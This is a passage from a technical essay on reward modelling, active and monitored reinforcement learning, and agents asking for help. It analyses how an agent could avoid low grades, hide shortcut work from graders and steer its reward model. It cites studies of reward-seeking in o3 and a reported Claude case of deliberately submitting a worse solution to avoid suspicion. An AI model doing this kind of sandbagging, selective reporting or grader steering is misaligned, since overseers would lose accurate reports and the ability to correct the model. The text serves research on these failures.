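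The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text, measured how far training had moved the language model from its starting point. In the first round, once this distance passed about 200, the quality of the responses collapsed and their average score fell below zero. By the fourth round, scores stayed positive even at large distances.

This was true for three ways of choosing the labels for the fourth reward model: all 4,000, only the newest 1,000, or a mixture of 1,000 from all four rounds. The last two used no more labels than the first reward model had, so they avoided the collapse because some or all of their labels were newer. Using all 4,000 worked best, especially at distances between 50 and 200, so extra labels also helped. But the newest 1,000 labels came from a policy that earlier labels had helped to train, so using only those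 1,000 did not remove the need to collect the earlier ones. The experiments did not include 4,000 labels taken entirely from the original model, so they don't show how much extra early labels alone would have helped.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger saving. The Google DeepMind team compared several training schedules, using a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and simulated annotators. Offline training collected every label on the original model's responses before improving the model. Periodic training collected 25,600 labels at a time, then retrained on all the labels so far. Online training updated the reward model and the language model after every 64 labels.

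The best online method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000. The comparison used the best saved version of the offline model, so training it for too long doesn't explain the difference. Better timing can't explain all of the tenfold saving, though, because the best method also estimated its own uncertainty and used it to choose which responses to compare. It also added a small positive constant to the training signal. Earlier online methods collapsed after a certain amount of training even though new labels kept arriving, and this constant prevented the collapse.

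Some of the benefit of updating a reward model requires no new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that retrains the reward model on the original labels as the language model changes, giving more weight to responses that the current language model is more likely to write than the original was. If the current model is ten times as likely to write a response, that response's label counts ten times as much. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. For the report writer, the method would make better use of old grades on reports like the ones the model now writes, but it could not supply a judgment on a kind of report that no specialist had graded.

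*Cooper* (2025) trains the reward model and the language model together, also without manual labels, and gets better results than training with a fixed reward model. But its reward model compares each response with a reference answer, and there is no reference answer for a research report.

### Resuming feedback and stopping again

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) corrected faulty human-written reward functions in rounds. In one of its four simulated tasks, a reward for high average speed led self-driving cars to block a motorway on-ramp so that no other cars could join. In each round, simulated annotators compared the agent's current behaviour with that of a reference policy, and the method mainly lowered rewards that had been too high.

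After two updates, this method did better than every alternative on three tasks and matched the best alternative on the traffic task. One alternative also collected comparisons throughout training, but it learned the reward from scratch and chose pairs by uncertainty, so the advantage came from the starting reward and the choice of comparisons as well as from continued feedback. The researchers then trained agents for longer on some of the corrected rewards without further feedback. Performance held steady or improved on the traffic and pandemic lockdown tasks, but it eventually got worse on a task about giving insulin to diabetes patients.

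Feedback that resumes late may also fail to undo the damage. In another version of their experiment, Wolf and colleagues carried the same language model forward from round to round instead of resetting it. After the model had exploited the earlier reward models, training with new labels and new reward models did not correct it, and its average score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. If the company learns from late grades that the report writer has gone wrong, it may have to return to an earlier saved version of the model before it resumes training.

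## How an agent can gain by avoiding a grade

An agent that controls its own queries may go without a grade for either of two reasons. First, the grade might not change what the agent does next, so the query isn't worth making. This leads to the front-loaded schedule, in which the agent can stop querying too soon but still aims at the true reward. Second, a low grade would reduce the agent's score, so the agent has a reason to leave its worst work ungraded.

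### Unseen rewards in the formal problem

In active reinforcement learning only the first reason applies, because the return includes every reward, seen or not. Suppose the agent has written a report that would get the grade $g$. Let $V_1$ be the reward it expects from later reports if it learns the grade, and $V_0$ the reward it expects if it doesn't. Asking is worth $g - c + V_1$ and not asking is worth $g + V_0$, so the gain from asking is

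$$(g - c + V_1) - (g + V_0) = V_1 - V_0 - c.$$

The grade cancels. As Schulze and Evans point out, an agent that doesn't look at a bad grade merely escapes being punished knowingly.

Krueger and colleagues add that in a bandit, the agent should try an action it believes to be worse only if it will query the reward, since otherwise it loses reward without learning anything. An agent with this objective therefore gets grades for its doubtful experiments and leaves its routine work ungraded, which is the opposite of what an agent that avoids low grades does.

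The second reason comes from the training code. The program doesn't know what grade an ungraded report would have received, so it has to record some other number or none. If it records $u$, the gain from asking becomes

$$(g - u) + V_1 - V_0 - c,$$

and the grade no longer cancels. Whenever the agent expects a grade below $u$, it has a reason not to ask that has nothing to do with information. The agent does not have to understand this, because training can reinforce the habit of writing a certain kind of report and not submitting it for grading.

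### A careful report and a shortcut

Suppose the report writer can either do careful work, which the specialist would grade 0.6, or take a shortcut such as citing sources it hasn't read, which the specialist would grade 0.2. The reward model predicts 0.6 for the careful report and 0.9 for the shortcut. The query cost is 0.1.

For an ungraded report, the training program can record zero, record the reward model's prediction, or drop the report from training. The table compares the resulting scores with those in the formal problem and leaves out any value of the information.

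| What the agent does | Formal problem | Zero | Reward model | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful report, asks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Careful report, doesn't ask | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | none |
| Shortcut, asks | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Shortcut, doesn't ask | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | none |

In the formal problem, an agent that knows these grades does careful work without asking for a grade. If the program instead records the reward model's prediction, the agent takes the shortcut, again without asking. Over 100 reports it scores 90, but the reports are worth only 20 to the company, compared with 60 for careful work. The agent would do the same even if grading were free, because an ungraded shortcut would still score 0.9 and a graded one 0.2.

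### Recording zero

If the program records zero for ungraded reports, the agent gains by skipping a query only when the grade $g$ is less than the query cost $c$. With grades between 0 and 1 and a query cost of 0.1, only nearly worthless reports meet this condition. The agent therefore does best by working carefully and querying every time, which wastes 0.1 per report once it has nothing new to learn from the grades.

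The effect reverses if grades can be negative, and training code often makes some of them negative by subtracting the average grade. If the program subtracts the average first and then assigns zero to ungraded reports, those reports count as average, so the agent gains by skipping the query on any report that would score below the average plus $c$.

Suppose the agent can predict its own grades, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and asks for a grade only when it would be more than 0.1 above the average. The average is 0.5, so the agent asks only about reports that would get more than 0.6. The graded reports now average 0.8, and an overseer who looked only at them would overestimate the agent's average grade by 0.3. If the program then recalculates the average from the graded reports, the agent asks only about reports that would get more than 0.9, and the new average is 0.95. After the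 next recalculation, a report would need more than 1.05 to be worth submitting, so the agent stops asking.

### Recording the reward model's prediction

If $\hat r$ is the reward model's prediction for a report, asking pays, apart from any value of the information, only when

$$g - c > \hat r,$$

that is, when the reward model underrates the report by more than the query cost. The agent leaves everything else ungraded, including all the work that the reward model overrates.

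This selective querying biases the data for the next reward model. Suppose the current model's errors are spread evenly from 0.3 too low to 0.3 too high, and the agent can tell which reports the model underrates. With a query cost of 0.1, the agent asks only where the prediction is between 0.1 and 0.3 too low. The grades average 0.2 above the predictions, so the overseer may conclude that the model generally scores reports too low. Retraining on those grades would raise the model's predictions and leave the overrated work uncorrected.

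Uncertainty, which normally makes a query worthwhile, doesn't help here. Suppose the agent gives even odds that the specialist would grade the shortcut 0.2 or 0.9, and it has 100 reports to write. In the formal problem its best plan without asking is careful work, for a return of 60. If it instead writes one shortcut, asks, and then keeps whichever style is better, it expects

$$0.55 - 0.1 + 99 \times 0.75 = 74.7,$$

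a gain of 14.7. If the program records the reward model's prediction, the agent can score 90 without asking, whatever the truth. Asking would lead the company to correct the reward model if the grade was low, and the agent would again expect 74.7, which is a loss of 15.3. The same question is worth asking for one agent and worth avoiding for the other, although both have the same beliefs.

Standard language-model training scores each report separately, so it would capture only part of that loss. It would account for the gap between ungraded shortcuts, which scored 0.9, and graded ones, which scored 0.45 on average, but not for the way a grade today lowers the scores of later shortcuts. That gap is still enough to make the agent ask for grades less often.

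The outcome isn't certain, because early in training the agent will submit some shortcuts for grading by chance. If the company retrains the reward model on those grades quickly enough, the model's predicted grade for shortcuts will fall before the agent learns not to ask for grades.

### Dropping the episode

When the program drops ungraded reports, an agent gets no score for skipping a query. Skipping can still become more common, because many training algorithms compare each score with an average and make below-average behaviour less likely.

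Suppose half the requests are easy, with grades averaging 0.8, and half are hard, with grades averaging 0.4. If the agent asks for a grade every time, the average is 0.6, and a typical report on a hard request scores 0.2 below it. Training then makes the agent less likely to submit reports on hard requests for grading. Once it submits only half of them, the average rises to 0.67 and a typical hard report falls 0.27 below it, which strengthens the effect. The graded sample drifts towards easy requests, and the agent stops learning about the hard ones. Algorithms that compare several answers to the same request avoid this problem.

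The careful report still scores higher than the shortcut whenever the agent asks for a grade. But no score directly discourages a shortcut that the agent never submits for grading, so the company has to hope that good habits from graded reports carry over to ungraded ones.

### Separating the task from the monitor

Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, set out a framework for agents that can't always see their rewards. A Markov decision process is the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem in terms of states, actions and rewards. A monitored one has two parts. The environment produces the reward for the task, $r^E$, and a separate monitor determines whether the agent sees it. The monitor has its own states and actions, and its own reward, $r^M$, which can be a query cost. The agent's goal is to maximise

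$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\,(r^E_t + r^M_t)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. As in active reinforcement learning, $r^E_t$ counts even when the agent can't see it. The framework also covers requests that fail and monitors that the agent can turn on only by doing something else first, such as walking to a button.

One example is a household robot that gets feedback from its owner. If it spills water while the owner is out, no one gives it a negative reward, but the spill is just as bad. The robot should not conclude that it can avoid negative feedback by avoiding the owner or damaging the home's sensors.

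Parisi and colleagues tested several ways of handling unseen rewards on a small grid, where the agent has to reach a goal worth 1. Some cells carry a penalty of 10, and asking to see a reward carries a penalty of 0.2. The best policy avoids the penalty cells and never asks.

An agent that treated unseen rewards as zero walked over the penalty cells without asking, and asked only when it was about to collect the reward at the goal. An agent that ignored steps with unseen rewards learned to ask at every step, because only the steps where it asked changed its estimates. This differs from the drift in the hard-request example because the algorithms differ. A value learner that ignores steps with unseen rewards keeps its initial estimate for them, and its estimate for asking was higher. A third agent, which filled in unseen rewards with a reward model, found the best policy. Each agent's result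 was the same in all 100 runs.

The reward model worked here for two reasons that do not hold for the report writer. The first is that it scored every step, including those where the agent asked for a grade, and its prediction depended only on what the agent did in the environment. Any grade the agent received changed the score for that behaviour whether or not the agent asked again, so apart from saving the query cost, the agent could not score better by avoiding a grade. A company could do the same by training the reward model on the specialist's grades and using it to score every report, graded or not.

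The other reason is that the agent kept exploring. The proof that this method finds the best policy requires the agent to keep observing every reward, and the monitor to show true rewards whenever it shows any. An agent that asked only when doing so would raise its score could leave the reward model wrong forever. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) ensures continued exploration with a rule that sends the agent to the combination of state, action and monitoring it has tried least, whenever the number of tries falls too far behind the logarithm of the number of steps. The rule doesn't use the agent's estimates of the rewards. In effect, it sets a minimum query rate that declines slowly but never reaches zero.

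### Rewards that no one ever sees

Some rewards may never be visible, however long the agent explores. Kazemipour and colleagues consider an agent that can move up to reach gold, right to reach a snake, or left to reach either a snake or a treasure chest. The agent can never see what is on the left. Because their algorithm assumes the worst about such rewards, the agent takes the gold, even if the treasure chest is there.

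For the report writer, this rule would give the lowest possible grade to any kind of report that no specialist has graded. An ungraded shortcut would score 0 instead of 0.9, so the writer would no longer gain by hiding it. But applying the rule requires a way to tell which reports are of the same kind, because no two reports are identical.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, used neural networks, which can apply what they learn to new situations. Their agent waters plants on a 10-by-10 grid. It gains 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one, and loses 0.2 whenever it asks to see a reward. With a reward model, the agent quickly stopped asking and came close to the best possible return. When it treated unseen rewards as zero, it asked all the time, even on steps with nothing to water, where it lost 0.2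 and saw no reward. When it ignored unrewarded steps, it asked only while watering.

In another test, the agent could see its rewards only in the left half of the room. It watered plants properly in both halves, so the reward model had correctly filled in rewards that the agent could never see. The researchers then put cacti in the right half, where watering one lost the agent a point that it never saw. It watered the cacti about as often as the plants. As with the shortcut, the reward model overrated watering cacti and no grade corrected the error, but this agent had no way to ask for one.

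As a remedy, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points, then repeatedly drew ten of them and improved the policy against the most pessimistic one. A policy trained with a single reward model had watered one unfamiliar type of plant about 4 times per episode, and the new policy watered it 0.75 times. In a 2025 version of the paper, they also report that a policy trained on the average of the ten models watered that plant 1.23 times. Most of the reduction therefore came from using several reward models rather than from pessimism.

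The 2025 version also describes an agent that had stopped asking but started again after about six million steps, as its performance fell. The researchers suspect its networks had lost some of their ability to learn. An overseer who saw those new queries might think the agent had found something worth asking about.

### Steering what the reward model learns

If the company retrains its reward model on the grades it receives, an agent that chooses what to submit helps set the standard for its later work. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that learn their reward function while trying to maximise it.

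In the example, a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor asks a parent, and the answer settles which reward function applies. In a simulated version, the agent moves around a small grid. Collecting money gives a reward of 10 under the banker function, picking up a stethoscope gives 1 under the doctor function, and each step subtracts 0.1. If the agent asks no one, each function gets half the weight.

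In one test, either parent would answer "doctor", so an agent that asked could earn only the 1 point for the stethoscope, minus the cost of its steps. Using an ordinary trial-and-error algorithm, the agent instead learned to go straight for the money without asking, for a nominal return of $0.5 \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$. Under the doctor function, its return was $-0.1$, while going straight to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

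A steering agent can also ask too many questions. In another test, the mother always said "banker" and the father always said "doctor". The mother's answer was therefore certain, but the agent still walked to her before collecting the money because the banker function applied only after she answered. The detour reduced its return from 9.9 to 9.5. An overseer who only counted queries could mistake this behavior for diligence.

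Armstrong and colleagues give a formal condition that rules out this kind of steering. Let $h$ be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and let the learning process $\rho$ assign a probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ to each reward function $R$ after that history. The average reward function after $h$ is

$$e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\,R.$$

The process is *unriggable* if, from any partial history $h_m$, the expected value

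$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\; e_\rho(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, where $\xi$ stands for the agent's initial beliefs about its environment. The agent may learn which reward function is right, but it can't change which one it should expect to end up with. The report writer's reward model fails this test. If the agent never submits a shortcut, the reward model ends up rating shortcuts at 0.9, and if it submits enough of them, the rating falls towards 0.2.

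An agent can sometimes manipulate even an unriggable learning process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can press a button so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. The reward functions for a white win and a black win each still have a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent presses the button because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

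A stronger condition rules this out. A process is *uninfluenceable* if there is a fixed rule $\eta$ that gives the reward function for each possible environment $\mu$, so that

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h, \xi).$$

The agent's actions can then reveal which environment it is in, but they can't change that environment's reward function. Active reinforcement learning meets this condition because the true reward function is fixed and a query only reveals part of it.

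Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable if its designer defines the reward by what would have happened under a fixed policy. In the career example, the right answer becomes whatever the mother would say, whether or not the child asks her. Without that definition, an agent that thought the parents' answers were independent asked the father because he was closer. It expected a return of 5.2 but earned 2.45 by the mother's standard. For the same reason, the company should assign specialists by rule instead of letting the model choose between a strict grader and a quick one.

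The stronger condition is hard to meet in practice. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. A company that wants to revise its grading standards during training will therefore probably have a process that its agent could steer, so it has reason to limit the agent's control over what the specialist sees.

### Whether today's language models would do this

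A language model could deliberately avoid a grade only if a designer let it choose, such as by giving it a tool for requesting expert review. A milder version of the problem can still arise when a selection algorithm chooses the queries. Suppose the algorithm sends a specialist the reports on which three reward models disagree most. The reward models give the careful report 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the shortcut 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92. The algorithm sends the careful report for grading, while training on the average prediction makes shortcuts more common because their average is higher. The language model gets no reward for avoiding a grade, but training still moves it towards work that the reward models score highly and the specialist doesn't grade.

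The tests of monitored agents provide only partial evidence about language models. Mohammedalamen and Bowling used a method that estimates the value of each action. They leave to future work the methods that adjust the policy directly, which are common in language-model training.

There is better evidence that reinforcement learning can make language models respond to what their grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that company leaders value honesty, while the other's said that the grader rewards honesty and that the leaders value finishing the task. Each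 copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the models also sided with the grader more as training progressed. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. A separate model that researchers had trained to cheat on tests was more than twice as sensitive to the grader's preferences as the original model.

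Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos. The model had obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

These results make it plausible that a language model would avoid low grades if it could, but they don't show that it would. The grid agents could choose whether to ask but were not language models, and the versions of o3 could not choose whether to be graded.

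Researchers could test this directly with the method of Højmark and colleagues. They could train two copies of a model on different documents and let both request expert review at the same query cost. The first copy's documents would state that unreviewed reports receive the reward model's score, and the second copy's that they receive the grade an expert would have given. If the first copy requested fewer reviews of its shortcuts than the second, the query cost could not explain the difference.

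## Letting the agent ask when a case is unfamiliar

An agent that weighs each query against its remaining reward eventually stops asking. A different rule makes the agent ask whenever a case is unlike those it has already asked about. This decision doesn't depend on how much time is left or what grade the agent expects, so the agent can do months of routine work without asking and still ask about the last case it sees if it is unfamiliar. This is the best argument for letting the agent choose when to ask, and a proof supports it under some conditions.

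### A mentor who shows the safe action

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies agents whose mistakes may be irreparable, such as surgical robots. At each step $t$, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either picks an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the agent does that. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The agent never sees the payoffs, since in practice people find out whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

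The agent's chance of getting through all $T$ steps is the product of its payoffs. Its regret is the gap between the mentor's chance and its own:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. A product is much less forgiving than a sum. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000 steps. It isn't enough for the average risk per step to shrink as runs get longer, as in most learning theory. The total risk has to shrink.

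The agent also needs some way to apply an answer to other cases. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. Formally, for some constant $L$ and any inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

### Why rare questions fail in general

Plaut and colleagues proved that, even with this assumption, an agent's worst-case regret tends to 1 if the share of steps on which it asks tends to zero as runs get longer. In the worst case, such an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent knows every input in advance.

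The proof divides the range of inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't use an answer from one section to work out which action is safe in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, with $L = 1$ and inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1. The agent never asks a question in at least 9,000 of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. Each wrong choice adds a risk of 1 in 40,000 on average, and the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

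### Mentors whose rule the agent can learn

The agent can do better if the mentor follows a rule from a class that the agent knows and can learn. Suppose a doctor orders a biopsy for every X-ray spot above a certain size, and the agent has to work out that size. If the doctor orders a biopsy for one spot, she would also order one for any larger spot, so one answer can settle many other cases. In the 10,000 sections, by contrast, any combination of safe actions was possible.

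A class's *VC dimension* measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs on which the rules in the class can produce every possible combination of answers, and it is 1 for size thresholds. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and query rate both tend to zero if the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are not too concentrated. The second condition might be, for example, that no range of sizes comes up more than ten times as often as it would if all sizes were equally common. If an adversary can pick each input exactly, the class must instead have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is stricter. Size thresholds don't meet this requirement, because an adversary can keep presenting spots between the largest one known to be safe and the smallest one known to need a biopsy.

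A query rate that tends to zero means that longer runs need queries on a smaller share of their steps, not that the agent stops asking partway through a run. With one-dimensional inputs, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the share falls as $T^{-1/6}$, from 10% in a run of a million steps to 1% in a run of a trillion.

### Measuring distance from earlier questions

The algorithm keeps a set of candidate rules, draws one at each step and looks at the action that rule proposes. It then finds the most similar earlier case in which the mentor, when asked, chose that action. If there is none within a set distance, it asks the mentor. Here is how this might go for the X-rays with a distance limit of 0.5 mm.

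| Spot | Proposed action | Nearest earlier question with that answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 mm | Leave | None | Asks, and the doctor says leave |
| 4.3 mm | Leave | 4.0 mm | Leaves it |
| 9.0 mm | Leave | 4.0 mm | Asks, and the doctor says biopsy |
| 8.8 mm | Biopsy | 9.0 mm | Orders a biopsy |
| 8.7 mm | Leave | 4.0 mm | Asks, and the doctor says biopsy |

In the last row the agent has seen a very similar spot, but the doctor chose a biopsy for it, so no similar case supports leaving this one alone. If the risk changes by at most 0.002 per millimetre, a mistake within the limit adds at most 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe.

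The distance rule limits the harm from each mistake but not the number of mistakes. To limit the number, the algorithm also asks at random with a fixed probability, however familiar the input looks, and lowers the weight of any candidate rule that disagrees with the answer. These random questions are overseer-mandated queries, because the agent's estimates cannot lower their rate. The proof needs both kinds of question, so the best theoretical case for agent choice already includes a minimum query rate.

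### When a mistake cannot be undone

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to agents that also have to earn reward, in environments where an action can permanently close off better states. Their simplest example is the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and an agent that can learn only by trying cannot tell which is which before acting. Some earlier definitions of regret would count an agent in Hell as a success, because no agent could do better from there. The paper instead compares the reward that the agent and the mentor each earn from the same starting state.

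The algorithm again combines a distance rule with random questions. The main new step is to treat a departure from what the mentor would have done as the catastrophe. The agent can lose at most all the remaining reward by departing, so if the total chance of a departure is 1%, it loses at most about 1% of the reward available over the run. Both the average loss per step and the query rate therefore tend to zero, even with no resets and infinitely many possible states.

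For inputs on a scale from 0 to 1 and a run of 10,000 steps, the paper's settings have the agent ask about any input more than 0.01 from a relevant earlier question, and about a random 10% of all steps. The agent has to ask far more questions when inputs have many dimensions. Covering one scale at intervals of a twentieth takes about 20 questions, but covering every combination of ten such scales takes $20^{10}$, or about ten trillion. With ten dimensions, the random questions alone would stay above 10% of steps until the run reached $10^{22}$ steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly for this reason and partly because it requires perfect measurements of distance.

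### When the answer is a grade

Both proofs depend on the mentor showing the agent what to do, whereas a specialist who grades a report only judges what the agent has already done. Suppose the report writer in the safe-or-risky example gets a request of a kind it will never see again, and asking reduces its reward by 0.1. If the specialist says which style to use, the writer's expected reward before that deduction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, a net gain of 0.15. A grade would come after the report was written and help with no later report, so asking for one loses 0.1. An agent that maximises its own reward would therefore ask for advice in every one-off case like this, but never for a grade.

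The agent can also learn about more alternatives from advice than from a grade. Once the mentor has named an action, the agent can check every candidate rule against it, while a grade for one style gives the agent little information about four others. Advice also gives the agent less reason to hide weak work, because asking replaces that work with the mentor's choice. But the agent may come to rely on the mentor and learn little itself.

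Late judgments matter less when a company is training a language model, because a bad draft does no harm if no one uses it. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, apply a distance-based trigger to this kind of training. Their reward model compares two responses and also estimates how far the pair lies from the comparisons it learned from. The reward model judges familiar pairs itself, and unfamiliar ones go to DeepSeek-R1, a slower but more accurate judge. The method ignores uncertainty that arises because two responses are about equally good, since a better judge could not remove it.

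On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, accuracy was 68.0% without the judge and 88.1% when the judge decided every pair. Sending the judge the least familiar 27% of pairs gave 76.6%, compared with 73.5% for the same number of random pairs. The advantage was smaller and less consistent in the language models trained with these verdicts. When the judge decided about 18% of pairs, the trained model won 29.8% of comparisons on one benchmark with the least familiar pairs selected and 28.5% with random selection. In one setting, random selection did slightly better on another benchmark. The judge in these tests was another AI model, and its verdicts did not update the reward model.

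### Sharing the responsibility

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) describe experiments in which agents exploited frozen reward models, and conclude that people should keep giving feedback while the agent trains. They would like the agent to "share some responsibility for determining when feedback is needed", perhaps using its uncertainty estimates. Otherwise, they argue, giving relevant feedback in time could be prohibitively expensive.

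One reason to let the agent choose when to ask is that some gaps appear only once the work is under way. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured this by removing or obscuring essential information in tasks. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. An overseer who took questions only at the start would have missed most of the gaps.

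But Leike and colleagues wanted the agent to share the responsibility with the user. In their scheme, the user also watches for attempts to exploit the reward model and can warn the agent about bad outcomes before they happen. They also acknowledged that deep learning's uncertainty estimates were not good enough to reliably handle unfamiliar inputs, which are the inputs this kind of trigger depends on.

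### A pole that grows during training

*Ask-AC* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023; first appeared in 2022) tested whether an agent that has nearly stopped asking for advice will start again when its environment changes. At each step, a small classifier decides whether the agent acts alone or asks an adviser for an action. Each answer trains the agent to copy the adviser in that state and trains the classifier not to ask there again. This prevents the agent from depending on the adviser, but it also makes the agent ask less and less often.

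A second component, the state selector, can bring queries back. It compares the return the agent predicted from each state with the return the agent actually received. When the prediction errors rise sharply, the selector trains the classifier to ask in the states with the largest errors. Under the paper's settings, the selector would mark 21 of the 2,048 states in a training round if the average error had been steady at 1, and 142 if the error then jumped to 20.

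In one test, the agent balanced a pole on a moving cart. The researchers lengthened the pole from 0.5 to 1.0 after 100,000 steps and to 2.0 after 200,000, without telling the agent. In a simpler version with only the first change, an agent without the selector failed to ask where it needed help and recovered slowly. With the selector, the agent asked more after each change and adapted faster than either an agent that asked whenever its action probabilities were close together or one that received the adviser's action at every step.

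The advisers were programs already trained for each pole length, so they were always prepared for the new conditions. The selector also relies on returns that the agent can see without asking. The agent's inputs are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation, none of which directly reveals the pole's length. The error in its predicted returns revealed the change, but the report writer has no such signal.

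A more recent test supports the same conclusion for changes that the agent can detect. In *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026), agents crossing a simulated frozen lake asked a language model for advice only when their uncertainty passed a threshold. The advice made no difference on the kind of map the agents had trained on, but it led to a reward of 0.95 on transfer tasks.

### When the agent does not see what is new

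An agent can miss that a case is new even when an observer would notice at once. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied an agent in the video game CoinRun. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. In the test the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it. The agent could ask a second program, trained on the new levels, which action to take.

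When the agent asked based on uncertainty about its next action, it rarely asked on reaching the coin. It mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had made its mistake. A novelty detector based on the agent's internal state did better, but the questions it triggered showed no connection to the coin. Asking at random, at the same overall rate, clearly beat the uncertainty triggers and roughly matched this detector, probably because some random questions came early enough to help.

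The researchers then trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when to ask. The one that saw the screen asked on 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and never without it. The one that saw only the agent's internal state asked mostly near ledges, and less often with the coin in view than without it. This is probably because the agent had never needed to represent the coin. A company that judged novelty from its report writer's activations could likewise miss any feature of a request that had never affected a grade.

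Both controllers did far better than any other method, so asking at the right time may still be possible. The failure suggests giving the trigger more input than the agent's own representation. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) supports this with tests in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. In 15 of them, controllers trained under the test conditions did better when they received the raw observations instead of only the agent's internal state or action probabilities.

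Without that privileged training, no method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random with a tuned probability beat more sophisticated triggers in several environments, and simple measures of the agent's confidence significantly outperformed a novelty detector in ten. A designer therefore can't assume a trigger that works in one setting will work in another.

### Confident mistakes

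An agent that is confidently wrong does not recognise that it needs to ask. HiL-Bench gave models software engineering and database tasks, each with three to five gaps in the information, and a tool for asking a simulated person. With all the information supplied, four leading models of early 2026 solved between 86% and 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to find the gaps and ask, they solved between 5% and 39%. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps. In many failures, the model adopted a wrong belief and continued without detecting that anything was missing. In others, it detected its uncertainty but made the error anyway, so better uncertainty estimates alone would not have been enough.

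One reply is that agents can learn when to ask. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward for asking about real gaps and avoiding irrelevant questions. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between the two kinds of task. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), Jiang, Paris and colleagues trained a robot on records of which past human interventions had helped, and it then sent fewer unnecessary alerts. *EAPO* (2025) lets a language model learn when to consult an expert while it trains on mathematics problems, then removes the expert. The resulting models did better than models that learned alone.

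These results make agent choice look more promising than the untrained triggers did. But this kind of training needs evidence of when a question would have helped. In HiL-Bench, people planted the gaps, so they knew the right questions in advance. A company could build similar tests for its report writer, but they would cover only the kinds of gap its staff had thought of.

### When only the right answer changes

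Detecting novelty better cannot help if the inputs look the same and only the specialist's standards have changed. Suppose new medical guidelines call for a biopsy on every spot above 3 mm. A spot of 4.3 mm is still close to the 4.0 mm spot that the doctor once said to leave, so under the distance rule the agent would leave it too. The proofs by Plaut and colleagues exclude such changes by assuming that the mentor's policy is fixed.

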